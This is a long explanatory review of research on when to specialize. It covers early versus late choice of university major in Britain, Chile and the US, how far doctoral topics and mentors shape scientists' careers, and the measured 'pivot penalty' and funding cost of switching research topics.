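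The most serious alternative explanation is that Scottish employers prefer applicants with a related degree. In a separate postal survey of 1,455 graduates, the gap was 9 points after adjustment for field of study but disappeared when Malamud also adjusted for region of work. Because 71% of the Scottish group worked in Scotland, it is hard to separate the effect of Scottish schooling from the effect of the Scottish job market in this survey. Where people work also depends partly on whether they switch, so adjusting for it can hide a real effect. In the much larger administrative data, a gap of 5 points remained after the same adjustment. Local hiring may therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

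Comparing universities within each country gives the opposite result. Graduates of universities where more students change field are also more likely to take unrelated jobs. Malamud attributes this to selection bias, arguing that students who are unsure what they want tend to choose flexible universities and then remain unsure. If so, a simple comparison of early and late choosers within one country would make waiting look harmful even if it helped. The comparison between countries largely avoids this problem, but it covers only two education systems.

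### Does a better match raise earnings?

*Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) used the postal survey to study pay. Graduates who had switched fields earned 6–7% less in their first year than those who had stayed, and about the same after six years. Switching may not have caused all of the initial gap, since indecisive people might have earned less anyway. But switchers caught up quickly, which suggests that most of them had lost skills they could rebuild at work.

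Average pay did not differ significantly between English and Scottish graduates in either year. This is weak evidence that the timing of specialization doesn't affect pay, because the survey could not detect a small effect. If seven more graduates in every hundred switch in England and each loses 7% of their pay, average pay there falls by about 0.5%. After six years, the estimated pay of Scottish graduates was 1% below that of English graduates, with a 95% interval from about 11% below to 8% above.

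Malamud suggests two other reasons why better matches might not show up in average pay. Better matches may mainly make people enjoy their work more, and early choosers can correct their worst mistakes by switching. Both reasons have some support in the survey. Switchers were less likely to credit their degree with getting them an interesting job. Scots were also about 10 percentage points less likely to change occupation between the first and sixth years, as one would expect if they had found better matches at the start.

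Existing research has also found no significant difference between students with broad and specialized curricula in earnings or unemployment shortly after graduation, according to *Depth or Diversity* (Seah, Pan and Tan, 2025).

In *Labor market returns to college major specificity*, Leighton and Speer (2020) found that early in their careers, US graduates in the most specific majors, such as nursing, earned 5–6% more than those in average majors and 15–20% more than those in the most general ones, such as philosophy. However, nursing and philosophy graduates differ in much more than how specialized their courses were, so these comparisons between subjects don't show how specializing later affects earnings.

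### A simulated reform in Chile

No country has randomly assigned students to early or late specialization, so Bordon and Fu (2015), in *College-Major Choice to College-Then-Major Choice*, used a model of Chile's traditional universities to simulate letting students choose a major after they enroll. Chilean students apply for a particular major at a particular university, and transfers are rare. In the model, students learn how well their major suits them only after starting it, and then either continue or drop out. Bordon and Fu fitted the model to data on test scores, enrollment, dropout and later wages.

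In the simulated reform, students enter a university without a major, divide their first two years among several majors, and then choose one. The results depend mainly on how much longer they must study to make up for the delay. Welfare in the table combines expected earnings, the costs of college, and how much students like their programs.

| System | Share who stay after two years | Change in average welfare |
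| --- | --- | --- |
| Current early choice | 75% | – |
| Late choice, no extra time | 88% | +2.5% |
| Late choice, one extra year | 83% | +0.3% |
| Late choice, two extra years | 78% | −0.9% |
| Late choice, extra time depends on courses taken | 86% | +0.9% |
| Early choice, one transfer allowed at a cost of one year | 74% | +1.0% |

Choosing a major later stops being beneficial when it adds somewhere between one and two years of study. Bordon and Fu consider the fifth row the most realistic, because a student who has already taken many courses in the chosen major needs less time to catch up.

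Students who choose early but can transfer once (last row) gain about as much as those who choose late. Being able to leave a bad choice easily may therefore be nearly as valuable as having more time to choose. Late choice keeps more students at university, while the option to transfer encourages more people to enroll but doesn't reduce the share who drop out.

With the extra time in the fifth row, the reform would raise average welfare by 0.6% for the quarter of students with the lowest test scores and by 2.7% and 1.4% for the next two quarters, but lower it by 0.6% for the top quarter. Women and students from low-income families are more likely to gain. Students whose scores already clearly favor one kind of major tend to lose, because they are delayed and learn little they didn't already know.

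Some of these gains and losses come from a change in classmates, not from learning about fit. When students of all majors take their first classes together, some of the ablest students are no longer grouped with those heading for elite majors and instead share classes with other students. Bordon and Fu also acknowledge that the model may overstate how many students would stay in college, since some drop out for reasons other than a poor match.

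### Choosing when to choose in the United States

American students can often choose when to declare a major. Bridet and Leighton (2015), in *The major decision*, found that those who declared later were more likely to work outside their field. This result resembles that of Malamud's comparison of universities and probably has the same cause, since undecided students wait longer to declare and switch more.

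Bridet and Leighton estimated a model in which students who specialize later learn more about their strengths but have less time to build specialized skills. They then simulated requiring everyone to choose a field on entering college. The share of workers who switched fields fell from 24% to 20%, but the share working outside the field they were best at rose from 23% to 30%. Expected earnings fell by 1.5%.

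In this simulation, early choice reduces switching but worsens matches, because people lose a lot by changing fields and many stay in one that doesn't suit them. Malamud found more switching among early choosers in Britain. Both results can be right because the effect on switching depends on how much people lose by leaving. So even when few people leave a field, those in it may be poorly matched.

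### How much does a first taste reveal?

The case for specializing later depends on students learning from the courses they try, but chance also seems to have a large influence on which major they choose. The US Military Academy at West Point randomly assigned cadets to take certain required courses either in the semester when they had to choose a major or afterward. *Timing is Everything* (Patterson, Pope and Feudo, 2019) found that taking a course in the deciding semester more than doubled the chance that a cadet would choose a major in that subject. About half of the effect lasted until graduation, even though cadets could change majors fairly easily.

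Some cadets may have discovered a real aptitude that others discovered too late. But because cadets were assigned at random, the two groups should have been equally suited to the subject on average, so many cadets' majors depended on the order in which they took their courses. The persistence of the effect is also an example of path dependence.

Teachers also influence which field students choose. Karnani (2022), in *Freshmen Teachers and College Major Choice*, studied a large Chilean university that randomly assigned first-year students to courses before they chose between economics and business. Their first economics teachers may account for 15–22% of the probability of choosing economics. A student who takes one course in each field may therefore be comparing teachers as much as fields. A second course with a different teacher would help separate the two but further delay the choice.

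Early choices can have lasting effects even when students know little. *High School Majors, Comparative Disadvantage and Future Earnings* finds that the field students choose at age 16 often affects their adult earnings as much as two more years of education would. For many pairs of fields, students earned more in the one they preferred, as expected if they know their own strengths. For other pairs, their choices looked random or even favored the field where they had less of an advantage.

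### From students to researchers

These studies concern people of about 16 to 20 choosing among whole fields, such as biology and law. A doctoral student choosing between two topics in biology already has years of evidence about the field, and the options differ less. In Malamud's model, people who know more about how well a field suits them should explore for less time. The Chilean students with a clear strength, who are worse off when they specialize later, may resemble trained researchers more closely than the average student does.

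The closest evidence on choices within a field comes from engineering. Malamud checked whether graduates worked in the branch they had studied, so a mechanical engineer who became an electrical engineer counted as having switched. Scottish graduates again switched less, but the gap was only about 3 to 6 percentage points.

The main British results also leave out people who went straight on to further study, a group that includes most future scientists. Malamud looked separately at whether these graduates moved to an unrelated field, and generally found no significant difference between the two systems. One explanation Malamud offers is that graduate study relies more than jobs do on what students have already learned in a field. Early choosers who switched would then lose more useful skills, so even those with a poor match may do better to stay.

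Students can also explore faster than researchers. A student can take courses in three subjects at once and have grades in all of them within months, while a research project can take years to give a clear result. But a researcher who moves between neighboring topics keeps many of the same methods and much of the background knowledge. In Malamud's basic model, no skills carry over between fields. When some do, a person gives up less by trying an alternative.

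## How far do doctoral topics shape the rest of a scientist's career?

A scientist who still works on her thesis topic at 50 may have found the right topic at 25, or she may have stayed because leaving got harder every year. Both cases show persistence, meaning that her early work predicts her later work. Path dependence is the causal claim that she would be working on a different topic now if she had started on a different one.

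Fourie's *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications* draws this distinction for journal articles. Articles with many citations after two years also tend to gain many later, but they may simply be better. Articles near the front of a journal issue receive more citations both early and late, which is stronger evidence of path dependence because an article's position has little to do with its content.

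The equivalent evidence for doctoral topics would come from students who got different topics by accident, which probably happens often. *On the shoulders of students?* (2011) cites a survey in which more than 92% of students had a supervisor who helped define their research project, and notes that science students tend to choose the supervisor before the subject. Many topics may therefore depend on which laboratory had a free place. But universities don't assign doctoral topics at random the way West Point assigned the timing of courses, so most of the evidence is less direct.

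### How far scientists move

*Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* compares the first eight and last eight papers that 14,715 physicists published in the journals of the American Physical Society, using a list of 67 topics. The number of physicists falls exponentially as the score for change rises from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change), so most changed little and very few left all their original topics. According to Martialay, in *Advancing the Science of Science*, those who changed topics substantially were just as productive as those who stayed. However, everyone in the sample had at least 16 papers, which excludes physicists whose careers ended early after an unsuccessful change of topic.

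The researchers then altered the publication records to see what keeps physicists close to where they began. When they replaced each subject with a random one, most physicists appeared to have moved a long way, so real moves must usually be to neighboring subjects. Counting each subject only once also increased the typical change, because physicists keep returning to a few core subjects. Shuffling the order of the papers made large changes much rarer, because physicists tend to continue with recent subjects rather than go back to their earliest ones.

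Early topics had less influence on these physicists' work as time passed, which is evidence against a simple form of lock-in where every paper on a topic makes another more likely. That kind of lock-in would make the oldest topics the most influential, because they have had the most time to accumulate papers.

The same study shows that a starting point can matter even if nothing holds a scientist in place. Its model treats a career as a walk along a beach, where each shell is a paper and neighboring stretches share most of their topics. The walker starts at a random spot and is equally likely to step left or right. The model leaves out talent, taste and reluctance to move, yet it produces changes of topic much like those of real physicists. Its walkers stay near the start only because their steps are short. Other explanations could also fit the data, but the model shows that persistence alone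 is weak evidence of why scientists stay near their early topics.

Doctoral topics seem to persist less when they are defined more narrowly. *Explore with caution* (2019) found that most physicists change topics but stay in the same broad area. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* mapped the work of 43 condensed matter physicists and found that their doctoral problem was often unconnected to their later research. They entered several problem areas as postdocs, abandoned those that yielded little, and had much more stable portfolios as professors. A physicist can leave a thesis problem but stay within one of the 67 topics in the larger study. That study's "first eight papers" may also include postdoctoral work. This evidence suggests that the doctorate influences a physicist's general area more than the particular problems they work on later, though the evidence on particular problems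 is thin.

Doctoral results may also matter less than later ones for staying in academia. Times Higher Education's *Postdoc publications 'more important for career than PhD success'* (2025) covers an analysis of more than 45,500 postdocs. Those who published a well-cited paper as postdocs were more likely to stay, but a well-cited doctoral paper made no such difference.

### What could lock a scientist in

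Skill is the most obvious possible explanation. In *Hiring for Knowledge or Skills*, Blomfield (2023) distinguishes what scientists know about a topic from the research skills they acquire while studying it. A student who learns to design mouse experiments for one disease can use that skill to study another, but much of her knowledge of the first disease is no longer useful. Skills should therefore keep scientists within a group of related topics more than on a single one. The physicists' moves to nearby topics are consistent with this, though a lasting preference for one kind of problem could also explain them.

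Equipment can keep researchers on a topic or force them off it. In the ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone long live the specialist*, de Rassenfosse offers the expert opinion that researchers often struggle to leave their thesis topic, but that graduates of a cutting-edge laboratory can also struggle to find another where they can continue their work. The sociologist Danell interviewed 26 people who had completed doctorates at a Swedish university in 2012. Those on research-oriented tracks held a series of insecure positions that depended on external funding, which could make it risky to apply with an unfamiliar topic.

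If job insecurity keeps people on a topic, tenure should free them to leave. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) studied roughly 5,000 faculty members who started a new line of research after tenure. Before tenure, their most successful papers were on the topics they later kept, so they seem to have stayed with what worked. After tenure, their papers on those topics did substantially worse than before, and worse than their papers on new topics. They may have kept the old topics too long, but people who keep a topic because of unusually good results should expect more ordinary results later, even if the topic is as good as ever. The sample also leaves out anyone who tried to start a new line of research and failed.

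The effect of networks is harder to judge because people have good reasons to stay close to a strong group. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022), the advisors of the graduates who remained least independent had h-indexes (a measure that combines papers and citations) 9–10% higher than other graduates' advisors. Some of these graduates may have kept collaborating because it was valuable rather than because they couldn't leave.

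The best evidence of path dependence concerns scientists' willingness to take risks. Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström (2026), in *Risk in science*, studied doctoral students and supervisors in the life sciences in Sweden. Students whose supervisors took more risks in research also took more themselves. The association lasted for ten years, even after students had left the university and switched topics. Differences between supervisors accounted for about a quarter of the variation in risk-taking among students.

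Adventurous students may choose adventurous supervisors, so Shibayama and colleagues compared otherwise similar students and also looked at students whose supervisor was replaced partway through. The longer the first supervisor had stayed, the more the student resembled that supervisor and the less they resembled the replacement. The length of supervision should not have mattered so much if students had merely picked someone like themselves. The lasting influence here is on attitude rather than topic, and a taste for risk might even encourage a student to leave the thesis topic. Breadth may also pass from supervisor to student, since generalists often trained under generalists.

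### Do scientists hold on to the ideas of their youth?

*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a paper in *Science* by Haochuan Cui and colleagues. They followed 12.5 million scientists who published at least three works between 1960 and 2020. The average age of the works a scientist cited rose by about a month with each year of their career. Older scientists were better at connecting areas that nobody had linked before, but their papers were less disruptive.

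If the average age of a scientist's references rises by one month per year, the drift is slow. If she never updated her reading, her references would get twelve months older every year. They would age by one month per year if she kept citing a twelfth of them forever and kept the rest as recent as they had always been. At that rate, her references would be two years older on average after 24 years. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that references have been getting older across science for about a century, so some of the drift may have nothing to do with individual scientists.

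The fall in disruption is larger. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, Cui and colleagues found that about 25% produced a paper in the most disruptive tenth early in their careers, and that the probability then dropped sharply in every field. Larrègue and Gingras doubt that this drop reflects originality. A paper can have a positive disruption score with only three citations, if two of the citing papers don't cite its sources. In Cui and colleagues' data, 57.5% of papers from Iraq and 56% from Nigeria have positive scores, compared with 26.9% from China, although the average career age in all three countries is 5.2 to 5.5 years. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the score may partly reflect local citation habits.

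This is a strong objection to comparing countries with the index, but other measures give some support to the decline with age. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) used only papers with at least five citations and classified those citations in several ways. All the scores it reports for academic age fell as scientists got older, and the disruption scores fell most. Younger and older scientists' papers seem to play different roles in the literature.

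Even so, a decline with age is weak evidence that a doctorate keeps scientists on its topic. Steimer notes that senior scientists spend more time on leadership, administration and reviewing, which leaves less time for keeping up with new work. That would apply equally to someone who had changed topics three times and someone who never had.

### How long is too long on the first topic?

Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, address lock-in more directly. They asked 270 mid-career life scientists how much time they had spent on each topic during their doctoral and postdoctoral training, then traced their publications for 15 years after the PhD. Spending more time on the first topic helped scientists produce novel work later, up to a point, as they learned the topic. Those who stayed too long produced less novel work, even after they had switched to other topics.

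Time spent finding and formulating a research question was associated with more novelty, and time spent producing results with less. Both associations lasted for more than ten years after a scientist left the topic. Mattsson and Shibayama conclude that trial and error in choosing questions builds a creative skill that carries over to other topics. If they are right, a student who is given a finished question by a supervisor misses some of the most useful training in a doctorate, even if the topic suits them well.

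The peak of the curve doesn't establish when a scientist should leave a doctoral topic. A sample of 270 can be enough to show that the curve bends but not exactly where it peaks, and the best time to leave probably differs between a topic that takes six months to learn and one that takes four years. Selection is also a problem, because imaginative students may enjoy formulating questions and get bored with a topic sooner, in which case they would have produced more novel work even without switching early. All 270 were still scientists in mid-career, so the study can't show whether an early switch had driven others out.

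### Moving away from a mentor's topics

Time on a topic is one way to measure commitment. Another is how far a student's work ends up from the mentor's. Xing, Sun and colleagues, in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, used about 500,000 mentor–student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both, and treated dense clusters of linked papers as topics. They then calculated two things:

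- The share of new topics, R, is the proportion of the student's topics on which the mentor never published. A student with two of the mentor's topics and two new ones has an R of 0.5.
- The distance, L, is the smallest number of links between a student's paper and a mentor's paper, averaged over all such pairs. If two student papers are one and three links from one mentor paper, and both are two links from another, L is (1 + 3 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.

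In all three fields, students' total citations were highest at a moderate distance. Xing and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured distance using the wording of titles and abstracts, so the result does not depend on how they built the citation network.

The share of new topics, R, gives a better idea of what "moderate" means. The most-cited fifth of students were more likely than students in general to exceed any given R up to about 0.7 to 0.8, and less likely to exceed higher values. These students often moved well away from their mentors but rarely abandoned all of the mentor's topics. An R of 0.7 is not necessarily the best value, since it is only where the two groups' curves cross.

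Students who eventually received more citations than their mentors typically started on the mentor's secondary topics, on which the mentor had published relatively little, and then added topics of their own. About 1% of students surpassed their mentor only on the mentor's main topics, while about 37% of chemists did so only on secondary topics. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a mentor with fewer papers on a topic is easier to surpass there. But a secondary topic is also a practical compromise, since the mentor knows enough to help and has left more of the work undone.

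Collaboration followed a similar pattern. In chemistry and neuroscience, students who kept writing papers with their mentor after the first five years had less impact over their careers. In physics, lower impact was associated with heavy collaboration with the mentor during the first five years. Students who shared collaborators with their mentor had more impact in all three fields, so a mentor's network can help students without making them dependent on the mentor.

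Two features of the study may make independence look better than it is. Xing and colleagues measured distance from mentors over whole careers, and successful scientists may drift away because success brings money and freedom. The regression analysis also covers only people with careers of at least 30 years, so it leaves out students who tried to become independent early and then left academia, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute the falling side of the curve partly to the pivot penalty and partly to losing access to the mentor's network and resources.

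Woo and Shibayama's *Reproduction of Scientists*, which includes people who left research, linked 78,102 US doctoral graduates to their mentors and compared the text of each thesis with the mentor's papers from the preceding years. Graduates of mentors whose students wrote more distant theses later covered a wider range of topics, but they published fewer papers and, on average, stopped publishing sooner. In fast-changing fields, however, they kept publishing longer. Students who diverge most at the start therefore seem to run a greater risk of leaving research early, which a study of 30-year careers cannot detect.

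Mentors may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) studied eight highly selective economics PhD programs. Students published more if their advisor was prolific or worked in a closely related field, while writing papers with the advisor had no effect. The study then looked at the total output of each school's students. If prolific advisors make students better, a school with more of them should produce more student research in total, but if they mainly attract the best students, the total should not change. The school-level evidence of an advisor effect was much weaker, which points to selection, although it was strongest for the advisor's own research output. The advantage of working close to an advisor's field may therefore come largely from strong students choosing well-matched advisors.

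Choosing between early- and late-career advisors involves another trade-off. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) found that students of early-career advisors published more and received more citations, while students of late-career advisors produced slightly more disruptive work, by 0.006 on the index. Scientists' own papers become less disruptive with age, so students evidently don't just copy their advisors' current work.

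### Consistent careers and novel work

Long commitment to a topic seems to reduce novelty, but consistency can still help a career. In records of more than 80,000 sociology dissertations from US universities, linked to the graduates' later publications, graduates who published on consistent themes were much more likely to go on to advise doctoral students. A narrowly focused thesis made no substantial difference, but a thesis that combined topics in a novel way improved their chances of advising.

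These findings don't necessarily conflict with those on life scientists, because the two concern different outcomes. Becoming an advisor requires a university post, and a hiring committee can quickly see what a candidate with a consistent record would contribute. Novelty measures track unusual combinations of ideas, whether or not anyone hires the person who has them. Staying with one theme can therefore improve a scientist's chances of becoming an advisor while making their work less novel. Some of the link between consistency and becoming an advisor may also run the other way, because a secure post makes it easier to pursue one theme for decades.

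A scientist can also change topics regularly while keeping a consistent theme. Suppose a sociologist studies racial inequality in schools, then in housing, then in policing, spending four years on each. Her publications share a theme, but each move requires her to formulate new questions, which Mattsson and Shibayama associate with lasting novelty. She would resemble the physicists who change topics within a broad area and the students who begin on a mentor's secondary topic and then branch out. A colleague who spends all twelve years refining one analysis of school segregation would be equally consistent, but at greater risk of harm from staying on one topic too long.

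In sociology, later publications needed to be consistent but the thesis did not, so a student can try several questions during the doctorate and still build a coherent record afterward. Exploring conflicts most with building a consistent record for someone who must apply for jobs with only a few papers, because one paper on an unrelated theme makes up a large part of the record. For highly productive sociologists, additional consistency brought diminishing returns, so they had more room to take up something new.

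## What does it cost to move to a new research topic?

The earlier worked example assumed that each change of topic reduces a researcher's output by half a unit, but the real loss may be much larger or smaller. Researchers have tried to measure it by checking how well papers do when their authors move into unfamiliar areas. They have also estimated how much grant money it takes to persuade scientists to change direction.

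The largest study of papers is *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, by Hill, Yin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025). Its main finding, the pivot penalty, is that the further a paper departs from its authors' recent work, the less likely it is to become a hit.

### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues analyzed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 in 154 fields. They measured pivot size against each author's previous three years of papers and averaged it across the team. They then sorted the papers into 20 equal groups by pivot size. The hit rate, which averages 5% by definition, fell steadily from 7.4% in the group with the smallest pivots to 2.2% in the group with the largest.

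Three scientists who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One who had already studied the related MERS coronavirus had a pivot size of 0.18, a vaccine researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza had 0.51, and a modeler of crime data who turned to forecasting the epidemic had 0.95. When scientists enter a new broad field (out of 22), their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Hill and colleagues estimate that a move of this size lowers the hit rate by about 2 percentage points, a relative drop of 40%.

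The penalty appears on other measures too:

| Outcome | Lowest-pivot work | Highest-pivot work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that become hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Average citations, compared with the field and year | 30% above | 55% below |
| Average citation percentile | 58th | 36th |
| Preprints that reach publication within five years | nearly all | about two-thirds |
| Patents in the top 5% by citations | 8.0% | 3.8% |

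Data on 1.07 million preprints posted between 2015 and 2018 suggest that the main comparison understates the penalty for changing topics, because it leaves out work that was never published. If two-thirds of the highest-pivot preprints are published and 2.2% of those become hits, the hit rate for all highest-pivot preprints is about 1.5%. The lowest-pivot papers are then about five times as likely to become hits, rather than a little over three times.

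Hill and colleagues found no sign that large pivots are risky bets that occasionally produce exceptional papers. They compared the 10% of papers with the smallest pivots to the 10% with the largest. The low-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely to be among the most cited, depending on the threshold, and large pivots were especially rare in the top 1% and top 0.1%. However, these figures score each paper separately, whereas in the bandit model the benefit of a risky choice comes over years of further work on the new topic.

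The penalty appears in about 93% of fields. The ten exceptions contain only 0.18% of papers, and the three largest exceptions are small branches of computer science. Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so computer scientists can seem to change topics when they have only cited a newer edition of the same proceedings. The larger branches of computer science show the usual penalty.

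The penalty has also become steeper since 1970 in 88% of fields. This fits the burden-of-knowledge argument of Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the study.

### Comparing authors with themselves

Part of the gap between 7.4% and 2.2% may reflect stable differences between scientists, so Hill and colleagues also used fixed effects to compare papers by the same author. An author's lowest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than that author's other papers, and the highest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely.

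The gap between the two extremes then falls from 5.2 points in the raw data to about 3.9 points. So about a quarter of the raw gap comes from stable differences between people who usually stay close to their earlier work and people who usually don't.

Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* gives the two figures as 2.1% and 1.8%, but *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, states that they are percentage points. For a scientist with an average hit rate of about 5%, a gain of 2.1 points means about 40% more hits, whereas a relative gain of 2.1% would add only 0.1 points to the rate.

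Comparing papers by the same scientist doesn't show why the scientist pivoted on one occasion and not on another. A scientist may try something new because the old topic has stopped yielding good ideas, in which case staying would also have led to weaker papers. The study also counts every paper that lists a scientist as an author, so a statistician who spends a week helping a colleague in medicine can be counted as making a large pivot without changing research direction. Such side projects probably get less effort, and they are weak evidence of what happens when someone moves to a topic for good.

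### Why do large pivots do worse?

One possible reason for the penalty is that readers in a new area ignore a newcomer's paper because they don't know the author. If so, the penalty should shrink when an author's papers reach the same readers. Hill and colleagues found that it was 26% less steep when they compared papers by the same author in the same journal than when they compared all of an author's papers.

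This suggests that reputation explains up to about a quarter of the penalty. It might explain less, because papers in the same journal have passed similar standards, so comparing them removes some real differences in quality along with differences in audience. But a large journal has many groups of readers, and an author can still be unknown to those who would read a paper on a new topic.

Evidence from outside academia also suggests that reputation is not the main cause. The highest-pivot papers were 43% less likely than the lowest-pivot ones to be cited in a patent. Patents with the largest pivots were worth 29% less, judging by how the owner's share price moved when the patent was granted. Investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is well known among specialists in a technology.

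If reputation were the main cause, young scientists should also lose less by moving, since they have less reputation to leave behind. Among all scientists who published papers in 2010, the penalty did steepen with career length, by about 1.6% a year. At that rate, it is about a third steeper after 20 years, so most of it is present at the start of a career.

A closer comparison suggests the opposite. Hill and colleagues took authors who had each published five papers in the previous three years and compared each author's papers with one another. The table gives the estimated fall in the hit rate when pivot size rises from 0 to 1.

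| Years since first publication | Fall in hit rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 5.0 |
| 4–9 | 3.7 |
| 10 or more | 3.1 |

The differences between the rows could be due to chance, and a beginner with five papers is far from typical. Still, nothing here suggests that young scientists can change topics without a penalty. The results don't cover a student choosing a first topic, because a first paper has no earlier work to compare it with and so has no pivot size.

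Hill and colleagues think a lack of expertise is a more likely explanation. To test this, they looked at which journals papers cite together and classed each pair as conventional or novel, depending on whether it occurs more or less often than chance would predict. Earlier research had found that hit papers usually have mostly conventional pairs and a few novel ones. Papers with large pivots tended to have the novel pairs but not the conventional ones, as you would expect from researchers who bring fresh ideas but don't know the established work in the new area.

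However, weak grounding in established work, as measured here, seems to explain very little of the penalty. If it were the main reason, the penalty should mostly disappear among papers that are equally conventional and equally novel. When Hill and colleagues looked only at papers in the middle half of the range for conventionality, the fall in the hit rate over the full range of pivot sizes shrank from 10.1 points to 9.8. Once they accounted for pivot size, conventionality no longer predicted hits. Pairs of cited journals may be too crude a measure of whether authors know their subject, since a newcomer can cite the right journals and still miss an error that a specialist would notice.

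Help from other people reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. Large teams and teams with new collaborators tend to have more impact, but the penalty appears in large and small teams, with or without new collaborators or grant support. Scientists who make large pivots are less likely to have a grant for the work, probably because most grants pay for a specific plan.

### Pushed by a retraction

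Scientists usually choose when to pivot, so it is hard to tell whether pivoting causes worse results or merely accompanies them. Hill and colleagues looked for events that pushed scientists to move whether they wanted to or not. Journals sometimes retract a paper because its results were wrong or fraudulent, and anyone who was building on it may then have to find something else to do. The test had four steps:

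1. Hill and colleagues identified 13,455 retracted papers.
2. They found 164,988 scientists who had cited one of these papers before its retraction but had not written it.
3. They chose a comparison group of 162,793 scientists with similar publication records, who had cited other papers from the same journals and years.
4. They compared how each group's work changed after the retraction.

Relative to the comparison group, the exposed scientists' average pivot size rose by 0.025, and their chance of writing a hit paper fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both changes were larger for the 18,505 scientists who had cited a retracted paper at least twice, and so probably relied on it more. Their average pivot size rose by 0.037, and their chance of writing a hit paper fell by 0.7 percentage points.

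The result supports the idea that pivoting itself lowers the hit rate, because few of these scientists could have known that the retraction was coming. But the loss is surprisingly large for such small moves. If pivoting caused all of it, raising pivot size from 0 to 1 would lower the hit rate by 16 points. In ordinary comparisons within the same author's work, the drop is only about 4 to 5 points. At 5 points, a 0.025 rise in pivot size should lower the hit rate by about 0.13 points, roughly a third of the loss that followed a retraction.

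The other two-thirds may have a different cause. A retraction can damage a whole line of research, so later papers on it may attract fewer readers even if their authors never move. Scientists may also lose months redoing experiments that relied on the bad result. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that retractions may devalue areas of knowledge, and point out that this could hide some of the later decline by reducing citations to the exposed scientists' earlier papers. But it could equally reduce citations to later papers by those who stayed on the topic, and the study's estimate of the effect of pivoting would then include that loss.

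A smaller test in psychology has the same problem. In 2015, a project tried to repeat 100 published psychology studies, and 64 failed to replicate. Hill and colleagues followed 843 scientists who had repeatedly cited those 64 studies. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If pivoting caused the entire loss, raising pivot size from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by 112 points, which is impossible. With so few scientists the estimate is very uncertain, but such a small change of direction is unlikely to explain such a large loss.

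Forced moves may also actually set scientists back more than voluntary ones. Scientists who choose to move can wait for a good opportunity and prepare for it, while those who lose the basis for their work cannot. If this explains the difference, the ordinary comparisons are a better guide for someone considering a voluntary change of topic.

### Pulled by COVID-19

The pandemic gave scientists a reason to enter a new area rather than leave an old one. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 COVID-19 papers from 2020 with 2.63 million other papers from that year, and found a median pivot size of 0.82 for the COVID-19 papers and 0.60 for the others. Because the 2020 papers had not had time to collect many citations, the study judged each one by the share of its journal's papers that became hits between 2000 and 2019.

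On average, COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers. But the advantage shrank as authors moved further from their earlier work, and it mostly disappeared for those who moved furthest. This penalty for moving to a new topic remained after Hill and colleagues adjusted for team size, new collaborators, funding, and the authors' age and earlier success.

Larger pivots were associated with publication in worse journals in 60% of fields for COVID-19 research, compared with 90% for other research from 2020. Some of that difference may be noise, since several fields had few COVID-19 papers. How far researchers move from their earlier work may also matter less when a topic is so new that nobody has much experience with it. However, editors were unusually keen to publish on COVID-19 in 2020, so the journal a paper appeared in may not be a reliable guide to its quality.

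Unlike a retraction, the pandemic affected all scientists, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Those who moved chose to, often within weeks. Their results show what happens when people enter a field with almost no time to learn it, which may be when moving harms their work most.

### What scientists want in return for moving

The pivot penalty measures how well scientists' papers do after they change topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) instead estimates how much scientists want in exchange for changing direction, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research. That amount also reflects difficulties that never show up in citations.

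Most NIH applicants choose their own topics, but the NIH also sets aside money for topics it wants more research on and invites scientists to apply. Myers calculated how similar each of these topics was to each scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare subjects they shared. There were about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million pairs of a scientist and a topic. The scientist applied in about 1 in 1,800 of these pairs.

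Scientists were more likely to apply when a topic was close to their own and when more money was available. Myers compared the two effects to express the distance between topics in dollars. The calculation also had to allow for competition. A scientist may decide not to apply for a large amount of money because many others will, which makes money look less attractive than it is.

Getting scientists to change topics took a lot of money. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity attracted them about as much as a fourfold rise in the funding they could expect. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the amount at an extra $1 million a year. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), give an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that 10% more money changes similarity by about 1%.

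One standard deviation is a fairly small distance, and most non-specialists would call all of Myers's examples virology. The examples are three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, for a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys: a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

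Interest also falls off quickly with distance, so most scientists hardly consider topics that aren't very close to their own. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being among the closest 1% of scientists to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Some of the price reflects money scientists would have to spend, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Some reflects the time it takes to learn a new topic, and some may reflect what scientists enjoy. A scientist who loves studying Zika might demand a lot of money to work on dengue even if the research would go equally well. The estimate could also be too high if the NIH offered more money for topics that scientists found unappealing, because money would then seem to attract them less than it does. NIH staff told Myers that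 they often use these invitations to fill gaps in the research they fund.

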